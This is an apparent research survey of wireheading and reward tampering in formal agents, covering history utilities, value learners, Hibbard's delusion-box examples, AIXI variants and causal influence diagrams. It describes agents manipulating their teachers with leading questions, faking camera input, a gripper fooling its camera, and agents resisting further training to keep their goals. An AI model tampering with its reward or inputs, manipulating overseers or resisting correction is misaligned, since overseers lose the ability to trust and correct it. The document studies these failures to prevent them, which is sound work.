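A row of four squares illustrates how an agent's beliefs change. The third square is the goal, which the agent recognizes when it gets there, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and the agent stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. If the agent moves east and does not see the goal, its probability of being in the rightmost square rises from 0.33 to 0.45. If its first move is west and it does not see the goal, that probability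 falls to 0.05.

Suppose being in the rightmost square is worth 1 and being anywhere else is worth 0. The agent then gets an effective reward of 0.45 after going east and 0.05 after going west, although it has observed the same thing in both cases. A utility that depends only on observations would have to assign both cases the same value.

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the agent seems to receive a reward for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, so b(s) is the true probability of each state given the history, and ρ is the true expected reward. An agent with an incorrect model may score well on ρ but badly on R. Dewey's argument about tampering also depends on the agent having a correct model.

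### Value learners

Dewey's main proposal was for designers who do not know the right U in advance. A value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P₂ that gives the probability of each candidate after each history. It chooses

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σ P₁(h | g, a) · Σ P₂(U | h) · U(h),

where the outer sum is over complete histories h, the inner sum is over the candidates U, and P₁ makes the predictions.

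The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains the equation with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone gives each place a probability of ½ and can check which is right. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and checking reduces utility by 0.1. If the drone judged plans by its current probabilities, checking would seem pointless, because either destination would still be worth ½ afterwards and the drone would have lost 0.1. Dewey's equation instead uses the probabilities that the drone will have at the end of each possible history, so checking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the drone does it.

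The essay also observes that the inner sum depends only on h. Call it Ū(h), and the value learner becomes an ordinary maximizer of the history utility Ū. Whether it has a reason to tamper depends on P₂. Suppose a correct delivery at home is worth 1 and a correct delivery at work only 0.6, and that P₂ gives all the weight to whichever place the customer last named. A neutral question has an expected value of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8. A leading question that always gets the answer "home" is worth 1, so the drone asks that one.

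Now let P₂ be the probability that the customer is at each place, given the whole history. The customer would answer "home" to the leading question in either case, so the answer leaves the probability at ½. Delivering to the home is then worth 0.5, and the neutral question is better. With this choice of P₂, the correct utility function is another hidden fact, and Ū is the average of a hidden-state utility given the history. Before the drone acts, the average of its possible later probabilities must equal its present probability, whatever it plans to ask, so it cannot expect to shift the probability in the direction it prefers.

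Both rules fit Dewey's equation, so the equation alone does not prevent this kind of tampering. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing designs that learn from people by asking whether the agent would get positive expected utility from pressing a button that could rewrite human brains. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies agents that learn a reward function while optimizing for it. One pitfall it identifies is that the agent may manipulate what it learns. As a remedy, *Value learners & wireheading* proposes that the agent predict changes in its utility function with a model that ignores how its actions influence those changes. The model would be false, but the agent would no longer expect to gain from influencing the people who teach it.

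### What the replacement loses

Although ũ preserves the expected utility of every policy, it changes the agent's regret, which is the expected utility it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy demonstrates this with a small POMDP. Besides the start state, it has two states, s₁ and s₂, which give the agent the same observation. Action a₁ always leads to s₁, and action a₂ always leads to s₂. Under hypothesis 1, s₁ gives a reward of 1 and s₂ gives 0. Under hypothesis 2, the rewards are reversed. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of ½ and never perceives the reward. The calculation would be the same if the agent knew which state gives the reward but not which action leads there.

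No policy can produce evidence about the hypotheses, so every policy has an expected reward of ½ per step. An agent that knows the hypothesis earns 1 per step by always taking the right action, so the regret is ½ per step.

The expected reward given any history is ½, so the effective reward is always ½. Now an agent that knows the hypothesis also gets ½, whatever it does.

| Expected reward per step | With the true reward | With the effective reward |
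|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the hypothesis | 1 | ½ |
| Agent that does not know it | ½ | ½ |
| Regret | ½ | 0 |

The formula for regret explains the discrepancy:

regret(π) = Σ w(μ) · max EU(π′ | μ) − Σ w(μ) · EU(π | μ).

The sums are over environments μ, and the maximum is over policies π′. The replacement preserves the average over environments for any one policy, so it leaves the sum on the right unchanged. But the informed agent can use a different policy in each environment, and the replacement can change expected utility within a single environment. For example, under hypothesis 1, always taking a₁ earns a true reward of 1 but an effective reward of ½.

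In Kosoy's description, the informed agent knows how the environment behaves but has to pretend that it doesn't when it calculates the reward. Suppose there is a third action, looking, which reveals the hypothesis but earns nothing at that step. Over ten steps, an uninformed agent does best to look once and then take the right action nine times, earning 9. An informed agent earns 10 in true reward, so the regret is 1. With the effective reward, the informed agent also has to look, because otherwise its history contains no evidence about which state gives reward and each step is worth only ½. It therefore also earns 9, and the regret is 0.

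This matters for learning theory, where researchers often demonstrate that an agent can learn by showing that its average regret shrinks towards zero. Kosoy's original problem is impossible to learn with the true reward. Replacing that reward with the effective reward leaves nothing to learn, so an agent gets a perfect score even if it has no idea which state gives the true reward. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to use the imperceptible reward itself. She attributes the failure in her example to a reward that no experiment could reveal.

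ũ is also more complicated than u. The donor can state u in a few words: the net hangs over a bed. To state ũ, she needs a number for every history, and with two actions and two observations there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps. She could calculate each number from u and her prior as needed, but she would then be using the hidden-state model that ũ was supposed to replace. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm could need much more computation after the replacement, because it would not exploit the special form of the new reward.

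Finally, ũ depends on the prior. Ordinary learning causes no difficulty, because the evidence is part of h. But suppose the donor decides that her prior probability that the charity is careful should have been only 0.1. Her u does not change. Under the new prior, paying has an expected utility of 0.1, and a photograph raises the probability that the net hangs to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If she keeps the old ũ, she will still value a photograph at 0.8 and its absence at 0.2. She now expects a photograph with probability 0.26, so paying seems to be worth 0.26 · 0.8 + 0.74 · 0.2, or about 0.36. If the net costs the equivalent of 0.2 in utility, she will pay when she should not.

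### The objection that any policy is optimal for some history utility

A common complaint about history utilities is that they fit any behaviour. The early draft of Dewey's paper contains a short proof of this. Take any agent that chooses a definite action after each history. Let U(h) be 1 if every action in h is the one this agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent's own policy always gets 1, so it is optimal.

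The construction works even for preferences that seem irrational. Suppose an agent chooses A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. Utilities assigned to A, B and C alone cannot explain these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. A history also records which pair the agent was offered, so a utility function over histories can reward each choice separately.

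Tim Tyler used this proof in online discussions to argue that every computable agent, including a human, has a utility function. Critics replied that the function plays no part in the agent's decisions, because to compute it, you must first work out what the agent will do and then assign that action a 1. Tyler answered that the result is still a utility maximizer that behaves as the agent does, and that a general theory is valuable because it covers every case.

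Dewey held that reward maximizers characteristically take control of their reward, while history-utility maximizers have no characteristic behaviour because they include every possible agent. Tyler argued that reward maximizers are just as flexible. With enough invented memories of past rewards, he said, a designer could train one to produce almost any finite sequence of actions. Hibbard suggested a more direct method, which sets the last reward to U(h) and all earlier rewards to 0. Dewey replied that a reward maximizer receives its rewards from the environment as part of its observations, so a designer cannot simply declare them equal to a formula. The difference matters because an agent has a reason to tamper with a device in the world that computes U(h) and sends it the answer, but has no such reason if it evaluates U(h) itself when it compares its options.

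Kosoy takes the complaint more seriously than Tyler did. She considers reward functions that depend on both the history and the state of the environment, and notes that for any policy and any prior, it is easy to construct such a function that makes the policy optimal. Since every policy is optimal for some function of this kind, this sort of optimality cannot be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. She thinks instrumental reward functions, which depend only on how the environment would respond from now on, are a better model of goal-directed behaviour.

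Narrowing the input to a utility function helps us infer preferences from behavior. Suppose an agent sets a lamp on or off at each step, and we see it alternate between the two. Some utility function over whole histories makes this optimal. But if the agent earns one fixed reward for each step the lamp is on and another for each step it is off, alternating is optimal only when the rewards are equal, in which case every policy is optimal. With these rewards, alternating is evidence against any strict preference between on and off.

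Utilities over hidden states can be as permissive as utilities over histories, because a hidden state can contain a complete record of the history, and a utility function on such states can reward any policy. Knowing only that an agent maximizes some history utility tells us nothing about its behaviour. This is not an objection to a particular history utility, such as the donor's ũ, which ranks paying above faking without paying.

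### Histories that never end

Dewey's equation assumes that the interaction ends after m steps. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remove this assumption for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI's prior covers a vast class of environments that programs can describe and gives more weight to simpler ones. The original AIXI maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace this sum with a utility function u that assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history.

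With infinitely many steps, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent can take action 1 or wait at each step. The first time it takes action 1, at step t, it receives a reward of 1 − 1/t. It receives no other reward, and it does not discount later rewards. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever earns 0. Mennen gave almost the same example in 2012 and showed that a natural extension of AIXI's formula to infinite histories would wait forever. Mennen also describes a way out, in which the agent starts by picking a policy that falls short of the best possible value by at most some tiny amount, and then never reconsiders.

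Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring u to be continuous. For every infinite history ω, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps must approach u(ω) as n grows. Events in the distant future can then make only a small difference. The utility function in the waiting example is not continuous. A history in which the agent waits until step n to act shares its first n − 1 steps with the history in which it waits forever. The utility of the first history approaches 1 as n grows, but the utility of waiting forever is 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists when u is continuous.

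Continuity excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose the donor gets a utility of 1 if she ever learns that the net hangs, however late, and 0 otherwise. This function is not continuous, because she could wait any number of steps without news and still get 1. An optimal policy may still exist, so continuity is sufficient for one but not necessary. Her utility becomes continuous if the value of the news shrinks towards 0 as the delay grows.

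Continuity also makes u bounded, because the agent has only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. Boundedness matters for agents with priors as broad as AIXI's. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) showed that if the prior includes all computable functions, then under some further assumptions an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

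### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Wyeth and Hutter need finite histories because some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations. No algorithm can identify all these programs in advance and remove them. After some histories, the probabilities of the possible next observations therefore add to less than 1. Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation, and suggest we could equally well treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

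If the missing probability is a chance of death, the agent needs a utility for each history that ends. If it reflects ignorance, many distributions are possible, each spreading the missing probability over the ways the history might continue. In that case, Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its Choquet integral, which here is the policy's lowest expected utility under any of these distributions.

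The choice can reverse the ranking of policies. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 ends the interaction with probability ½ before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth

1 · (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1.

If the end of the interaction is death and brings no further reward, always taking action 2 is worth

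2 · (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔,

so action 1 is better. If the end is only a gap in the agent's knowledge, the worst it can assume is a reward of 1 at every later step, because this environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and it beats action 1. The two interpretations agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst continuation then adds nothing, just like death.

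The Choquet integral has the technical advantage that a program can approximate it from below whenever it can approximate both u and the probabilities of histories from below. The expected utility under the death interpretation does not always have this property, for example when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

The donor has a reason to prefer the death interpretation, because it lets her choose the value of a finite history. If she dies just after paying, the net may still hang over a bed, and ũ gives this history a value of 0.5. The Choquet integral would give it the value of its worst continuation, which is 0 if she could have lived to receive proof that a thief took the net.

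## Utility over the hidden states of a learned model

The donor could calculate ũ because she already had a model in which her charity was careful or careless and a net did or did not hang over a bed. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings starts without such a model. Hibbard proposes that it first infer a model from its history, then compute utility from the model's states. The idea came from his dogs, which were out of sight and silent as he wrote. He believed, based on a mental model built from earlier observations, that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Watching a film on television that evening would change what he saw, but not what he believed about the kitchen.

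### From a history to a utility

A model here is a program q that receives the agent's actions, may use random numbers, and produces observations. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h. A program of |q| bits has a prior weight of 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight. In the first step, the agent picks the program

λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|), with the maximum over all programs q.

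By Bayes' rule, λ(h) is the most probable program given the history. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 at each step gives these observations a probability of 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125. If the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, its prior weight is twice as large, so the agent picks it. After ten observations, eight of them 1s, the first program makes the history about 6.9 times as probable as the fair-coin program does. This outweighs the factor of two in the prior, so the agent switches to the first program.

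As the program runs, it passes through a sequence of internal states z. The utility function u_q(h, z) can depend on these states as well as on the history. The agent is usually uncertain about z, so in the second step it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), with q = λ(h) and the sum over all internal histories z.

Hibbard calls this a model-based utility function. Like ũ, u assigns a number to every history, but it averages only over the hidden states of the most probable environment rather than over all the candidate environments.

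The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model, and Hibbard considers three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. The model and the utility function can then both be in place from step 1.
- The designer knows something about the environment but cannot model all of it in advance. Hibbard puts the physical world in this class. The utility function can contain specifications, such as a person's name, description and photograph, and the agent looks for a part of its learned model that matches them.
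- The designer knows nothing about the environment. A model-based utility function is then impossible.

Hibbard doubts that other utility functions would do better in the last case. A designer who knows nothing about the environment has no way to choose a good function of observations. Using a reward signal doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires assuming that the signal accurately reflects what the agent should do, which is already a large assumption about the environment.

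A new agent has no model to match the specifications against. Hibbard therefore gives it a training utility function, which makes it explore and learn until step M, when it switches to its mature function u. The designer can choose M in advance or let the agent switch once its predictions are accurate enough. In many real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, and Hibbard suggests it could alternate between the two functions.

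### An environment with a hidden bit

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three bits, s, r and v, which change at every step:

- sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01
- rₜ = sₜ₋₁
- vₜ = rₜ₋₁

The operation xor gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The agent's observation consists of two bits, o and p, and its action consists of four bits, a, b, c and d. When b is 0, the agent observes the environment, so o = s and p = v. When b is 1, it observes the values it chose, so o = c and p = d. The bits b, c and d therefore work as a delusion box. None of the agent's actions affects s, r or v.

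Without noise, the environment repeats a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (seen as o) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (seen as p) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The only other possibility is that all three bits are 0, in which case they stay at 0 until noise flips s. Noise can also take the environment from step 7 of the cycle into this state.

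Two bits cannot generate this cycle, because they have only four combinations of values and the sequence takes seven steps to repeat. At steps 1 and 4 the agent sees the same thing, o = 1 and p = 0, but it sees two 0s after step 1 and two 1s after step 4, so something it does not see must differ between them. The position in the cycle also cannot be stored in o and p, because if the agent overwrites them for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway. The environment must therefore have at least three bits besides o and p.

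Hibbard argues that after enough training the agent will very probably learn the true rules. He wrote a short program to check rules of the simplest form that could work, in which two of the bits are copies and the third combines two bits by "and", "or" or "xor". Of 1,458 candidates, only the true rule and the same rule with its inputs swapped fit the seven-step sequence. The agent is still not guaranteed to find the true rule, because s might by coincidence flip mostly at steps when a is 1, and the agent might then learn a model in which a affects s.

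The designer can state the goal without knowing any of these rules. The agent gets 1 if a equals the environment variable that o and p do not show, and 0 otherwise. In the learned model, that variable is r, so the mature utility at step t is 1 when aₜ = rₜ.

### Why the agent leaves the box alone

The agent chooses aₜ before it receives the observation at step t. But rₜ = sₜ₋₁, so an agent that saw sₜ₋₁ already knows rₜ and can match it. An agent that always keeps b at 0 therefore gets the maximum utility of 1 at every step.

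Now suppose the agent sets b to 1 at step t. To match rₜ₊₁, it needs to know sₜ, which it did not see. At best it can work out rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁, and the noise at step t is independent of everything it has observed. So its guess is right with probability at most 0.99, and step t + 1 is worth at most 0.99. No other step can be worth more than 1, so the agent cannot make up the loss. Every plan that uses the box is worse than keeping b at 0, as long as the step after the agent uses it has some weight.

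Hibbard reaches the same conclusion from the formula for u. If the agent picks the more likely value of r, its utility is the probability of that value. To maximize utility, the agent must therefore bring this probability as close to 1 as possible, which requires it to keep observing the environment.

The loss grows with the time since the agent last looked. A flip of s reaches r one step later, and again three, four and five steps later. It then misses two steps, and the pattern repeats every seven steps. Let w be the number of past noise terms, each of which may or may not have been a flip, that now affect r and that the agent has not been able to check. Its guess is right when an even number of them were flips. Count each term as +1 if there was no flip and −1 if there was. The average value of a term is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the average of their product is 0.98^w. This average is also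 the probability of an even number of flips minus the probability of an odd number. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the guess is right with probability

(1 + 0.98^w) / 2.

| Steps since the last look | w | Probability that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.961 |
| 36 | 20 | 0.834 |
| 71 | 40 | 0.723 |

An agent that keeps its eyes shut ends up guessing at random, with a utility close to ½ per step.

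The argument depends on the noise. If s never flipped, an agent that had learned the rules could predict r forever, and losing its sensors would not lower its utility. Hibbard acknowledges this, but he considers our universe stochastic. Even with noise, the agent values observation only for the information it provides. Not observing for a single step lowers its utility by 0.01 in this example, so an agent that could gain more than that by turning off its sensors would sometimes do so.

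### A goal about something the agent can see

In Hibbard's second example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent observes directly. The environment again has three bits. Two of them, r and v, count to four over and over, and s gets a new random value every four steps and otherwise stays the same. The observation is a single bit o, which equals s when b is 0 and c when b is 1. The agent gets 1 when its action a at one step equals the observed environment variable at the next step.

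The agent first has to learn that o and s are distinct. If it overwrites o for one or two steps soon after a change and then stops, o returns to its earlier value, so something other than o must have stored that value. The phrase "the environment variable that is observed" then matches s.

Hibbard puts the long-run utility at 0.875 per step with the box off, because the agent can predict s perfectly at three steps out of four and has to guess at the fourth. This assumes that the agent sees the current value of s before it chooses a. But in his framework the agent acts first, so it has to predict two steps ahead. Each new random value then forces it to guess at two steps out of four, which lowers the utility to 0.75. With the box always on, the utility is 0.5 under either order, so the agent prefers to leave the box off.

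This would reverse if the agent got 1 when a equalled the next value of o instead of the next value of s. It could then set b to 1, choose c to match its previous a, and score 1 at every step. With the box off, o and s are always equal, so only an agent whose model represents them separately can have one goal and not the other.

The model therefore has to be accurate about the agent's own sensors. An agent that never tested what happens after it stops overwriting o might learn a shorter program with one variable in place of both o and s. Its goal would then be defined in terms of that variable, and it would use the box. In his 2013 note, Hibbard responds to worries about accuracy by saying that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler and more serious ways than wireheading, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head. But an agent's model could be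 accurate about everyday objects and still be wrong about its sensors.

### Why this does not contradict Ring and Orseau

Ring and Orseau's arguments hold however the agent makes its predictions, so they also apply to an agent that uses λ(h). Such an agent will use the box if its goal is about observations. In the first example, suppose the agent got a utility of 1 whenever o was 1. With the box off, o would be 1 at about half of all steps in the long run. The agent could make o equal 1 at every step by setting b and c to 1. This version changes the utility function but keeps the same environment and learned model.

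Hibbard's agent avoids the box because its goal concerns r, which the box cannot change. Its utility function u does depend on its actions, because o = 1 is evidence about s only if b was 0. But that dependence doesn't explain why it avoids the box, since the prediction-seeking agent's utility also depends on its actions and that agent uses the box.

A utility function that takes states as input can still reward self-delusion. A model can include the agent's screen among its states, so a donor who wants her screen to show a photograph has a goal about the state of the world, but a fake would satisfy it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on what the paper calls the inner state of its world model. But it also gives an example of a state-based utility function that directly rewards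 self-delusion. Hibbard replied privately that his model-based functions are different in spirit from the inner-state functions in the theorem.

His own paper offers two examples and no general theorem, and he describes this as a limitation.

### Would the agent rewrite its goal?

Hibbard proves, under three assumptions, that an agent able to change its own program will not replace u with a utility function that favours the box. The assumptions are that the agent discounts the future by a constant factor γ per step, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its program only for a strict improvement.

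In this setting, a policy chooses both an action and the policy that will take over at the next step after each history. Let π* be the policy that always picks the pair with the highest discounted sum of u, and that keeps itself in place if there is a tie. Suppose that after some history it took an action a and handed over to a different policy π′. Since π* would have kept itself in place in a tie, π′ must be worth more than π* after a. Then π′ must also be worth more than π* after some next observation. Both have the same current utility u at that point, so π′ must choose a more valuable pair than π* does. But π* chooses the best available pair, which is a contradiction.

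Hibbard notes that this agrees with Jürgen Schmidhuber's analysis of the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful by its present standards. The proof works for any utility function, including one that rewards the agent for using the box, so it does not rule out tampering by an agent that already has a reason to tamper. It shows only that an agent without such a reason will not acquire one by choosing a new goal.

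The result does not prevent the agent from improving its predictions. The agent evaluates a change of goal by using its current model to predict the consequences, but it revises that model based on its history. In Hibbard's framework this revision is automatic, and the agent does not choose it to increase its utility.

### Averaging over every program

Mennen also wants utility to depend on the world behind the observations, but does not pick out a single model. AIXI's prior consists of deterministic programs, so a program q and a sequence of actions y together fix everything that happens, whether the agent sees it or not. Mennen's utility function U(q, y) takes both as its input. The agent maximizes

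Σ 2^(−|q|) · U(q, y), with the sum over all programs q that are consistent with the history so far.

In this sum, y is the full sequence of actions the agent's policy produces when it interacts with q. Mennen assumes that U is bounded.

As with ũ, a faked photograph does not raise the donor's utility, because a program in which a thief took the net has a utility of 0 whatever appears on her screen. Mennen concludes that such an agent is in no danger of wireheading, and that U only has to compute what happens in each program and how desirable it is.

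Mennen was responding to a history-based version of AIXI by a blogger called Anja. She objected that Mennen's approach only hides the difficulty, because somebody still has to specify which combinations of programs and actions contain a delusion box. Mennen replied that AIXI already considers both a program and its imitators, which send the agent the same observations while doing something else in the background. This answers a worry about the agent's uncertainty, since the agent gives weight to both possibilities, but it does not explain how U could recognize a net in the code of an arbitrary program. Hibbard's specifications face a similar difficulty, although they have to match only one learned model.

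Mennen's agent and Hibbard's can choose different actions. Suppose that, given the donor's history, the probability is 0.6 for a program in which her charity always hangs the net and 0.4 for one in which it never does. A hanging net is worth 1, paying costs 0.7, and for 0.05 she can ask someone who knows the truth. Hibbard's agent takes both its predictions and its utility from the more probable program.

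| Plan | Value under the more probable program | Value averaged over both programs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pay | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Ask, and pay only if the charity hangs nets | 0.25 | 0.13 |

She pays at once if she uses only the more probable program, but she asks first if she uses both. An agent that relies on a single program treats that program as certain, so it sees no value in testing it. Hibbard's training phase partly makes up for this by giving the agent a separate reason to explore.

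The difference between the two methods also depends on how the programs represent uncertainty. A single program could start by choosing at random whether the charity hangs nets. If λ(h) were that program, the charity's honesty would be one of its hidden states, and Hibbard's formula would average over it just as Mennen's does. Hibbard's formula can therefore count the same doubt about a charity fully or not at all, depending on whether one program includes both possibilities or each has its own program.

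Hibbard uses a single model for practical reasons. One program with random numbers can describe a stochastic universe, whereas deterministic programs can do so only as a distribution over many programs, which he considers more complex. No known algorithm finds λ(h) exactly, but the agent can limit its search to programs below a certain length, or use existing methods for learning Markov decision processes and similar models. Mennen's sum, like AIXI's, runs over infinitely many programs, and no computer can evaluate it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter write that their general class of utility functions for AIXI includes both proposals.

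### Tampering with the inputs of a reward function

Everitt and colleagues remark that Hibbard shows only in specific cases how his method works, and they look for conditions that apply more widely. They use causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each action, reward and other relevant quantity, and arrows for direct causal influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. When such a path exists, the diagram alone is not enough to determine whether the agent has that reason.

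An agent that maximizes a reward based on its observations can affect that reward by changing how its sensors work, which changes what it observes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

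In this example the agent and the reward function receive the same observations. This gives the agent some reason to leave its sensors alone, because it may need them to plan. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can corrupt that camera without affecting its own observations, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

One defence is to let the reward depend on the entire history, including actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. As in the proof from Dewey's draft, this function rewards the agent only for following that policy, which in the grid means taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. But a designer who could write this function could program the agent to take those steps directly. A useful reward function has to identify success without specifying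 how to achieve it. A history-based reward also cannot prevent its own replacement, because once the agent installs a new reward function, the old one can no longer penalize the agent.

Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with the other defence, computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. Observations then affect the reward only by changing those beliefs, and an agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens will not conclude that a diamond is in front of it.

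The reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult because training can change how the model represents them. Suppose the agent's predictive model represents 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

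An agent that expects a new model to change its later decisions may have a reason to keep its present model and resist further training. It could also protect its goal by making sure that the reward function changes along with the model. Hibbard's agent does something similar when it matches its specifications to a revised model. A designer can instead build an agent that plans as if it would always use its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent has no reason to influence future models, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

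This result removes the incentive to tamper with the model, but it does not guarantee that the agent will do its task. The reward function must still correctly identify from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the function scores incorrectly. Everitt and colleagues think that beliefs are interpretable in principle, because an agent that does not tamper with its model will keep a stable relationship between states of the world and its beliefs about them.

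Since beliefs only summarize the history, a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can, though beliefs are more convenient to use. If the observations never reveal progress on the task, the beliefs will not represent it either. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the reward function could give reward only when the task is clearly complete, so that the agent has a reason to produce evidence of completion.

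This would change the donor's goal. Suppose she gets a reward only when she is at least 99 percent sure that a net hangs over a bed, and she can afford either two nets or one net and a trip to see it. Her charity is equally likely to be careful or careless, so buying two nets would put an average of one over a bed, and buying one would put up half as many. But photographs would never make her sure enough, so buying two nets would bring her no reward. She would therefore buy one net and make the trip, which has an expected reward of 0.5.

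## How a hidden target is picked out, and what evidence cannot settle

A utility function over hidden states needs a rule for identifying which part of the model is the target. Hibbard's specifications and Mennen's U(q, y) both presuppose such a rule. A designer who wants nets to hang over beds could supply it by labelling examples, but the agent may settle on a different target that fits every example. Better feedback can sometimes expose this mistake, but no feedback can do so when two models predict the same observations whatever the agent does and differ on what the target is.

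### Targets that fit the same examples

Suppose an agent learns what the donor wants by watching her choose between charities, and models her reward as

w₁ · (nets hung) + w₂ · (photographs received).

Each choice rules out the weights under which another option would have been better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the remaining weights as a region bounded by inequalities and measures ambiguity by its volume. If every charity sends one photograph per net, her choice of a charity that hangs more nets shows only that w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. After a thousand such choices, the agent still would not know whether she cares about nets or photographs. But if she once gives up a photograph to get another net, then w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 as well, so nets matter to her at least as much as photographs.

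These two targets agreed only because the examples always paired nets with photographs. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes a rival target that is much harder to separate from the intended one. His essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* compares three ways to teach a system to build bridges.

The simplest way to pick out the target is to train a neural network to distinguish camera images of successful bridge-building from all other images, and use its output as the goal. The agent can then satisfy the goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned a similar trick, placing itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object. The designer can label examples of such tricks as failures, but the agent may later discover one that nobody foresaw, as it may with a fixed history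 utility.

Demski's second method separates prediction from the goal. The agent learns a model of the world only by trying to predict well, and a classifier learns from examples which states of that model contain a properly built bridge. If the agent thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should reject the plan because the predicted state contains no bridge. This method can also handle what *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that its goal uses concepts that don't match the real world. When the model changes, the classifier can learn the target again from the original examples.

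But people labelled those examples, and an accurate model of the world will include that fact. The classifier may therefore learn the target "situations that people labelled as bridges when they trained this system", which fits the training data at least as well as the intended target.

More labels cannot rule out the rival, because it fits every label by definition, and they can even strengthen it. Suppose people mislabel 2 percent of the examples at random. The rival predicts these labels too, but under the intended target they are errors that have to be specified separately. Specifying which of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 141 bits. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, the agent will prefer the rival unless the rival's description is at least 141 bits longer than the intended target's. With 10,000 labels, the figure is about 1,414 bits.

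The designer also cannot add a counterexample, since that would mean labelling the same situation as both a bridge and not a bridge. One reader of the essay asked whether this is just overfitting, as when a system that learns the piano in a green room concludes that piano playing requires a green room. A designer can fix that by repainting the room, but cannot remove the act of labelling from a labelled example.

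In Demski's third method, people judge the hypotheses directly. They might classify made-up examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. Those bridges count under the intended target but not under the rival, so people's answers can distinguish the two. Demski is not sure exactly how such a system should work. It would also have to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which he regards as a separate large problem.

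### When an experiment favours the wrong target

An agent that learns its goal from rewards faces a similar ambiguity. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent can never separate the reward signal from what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward.

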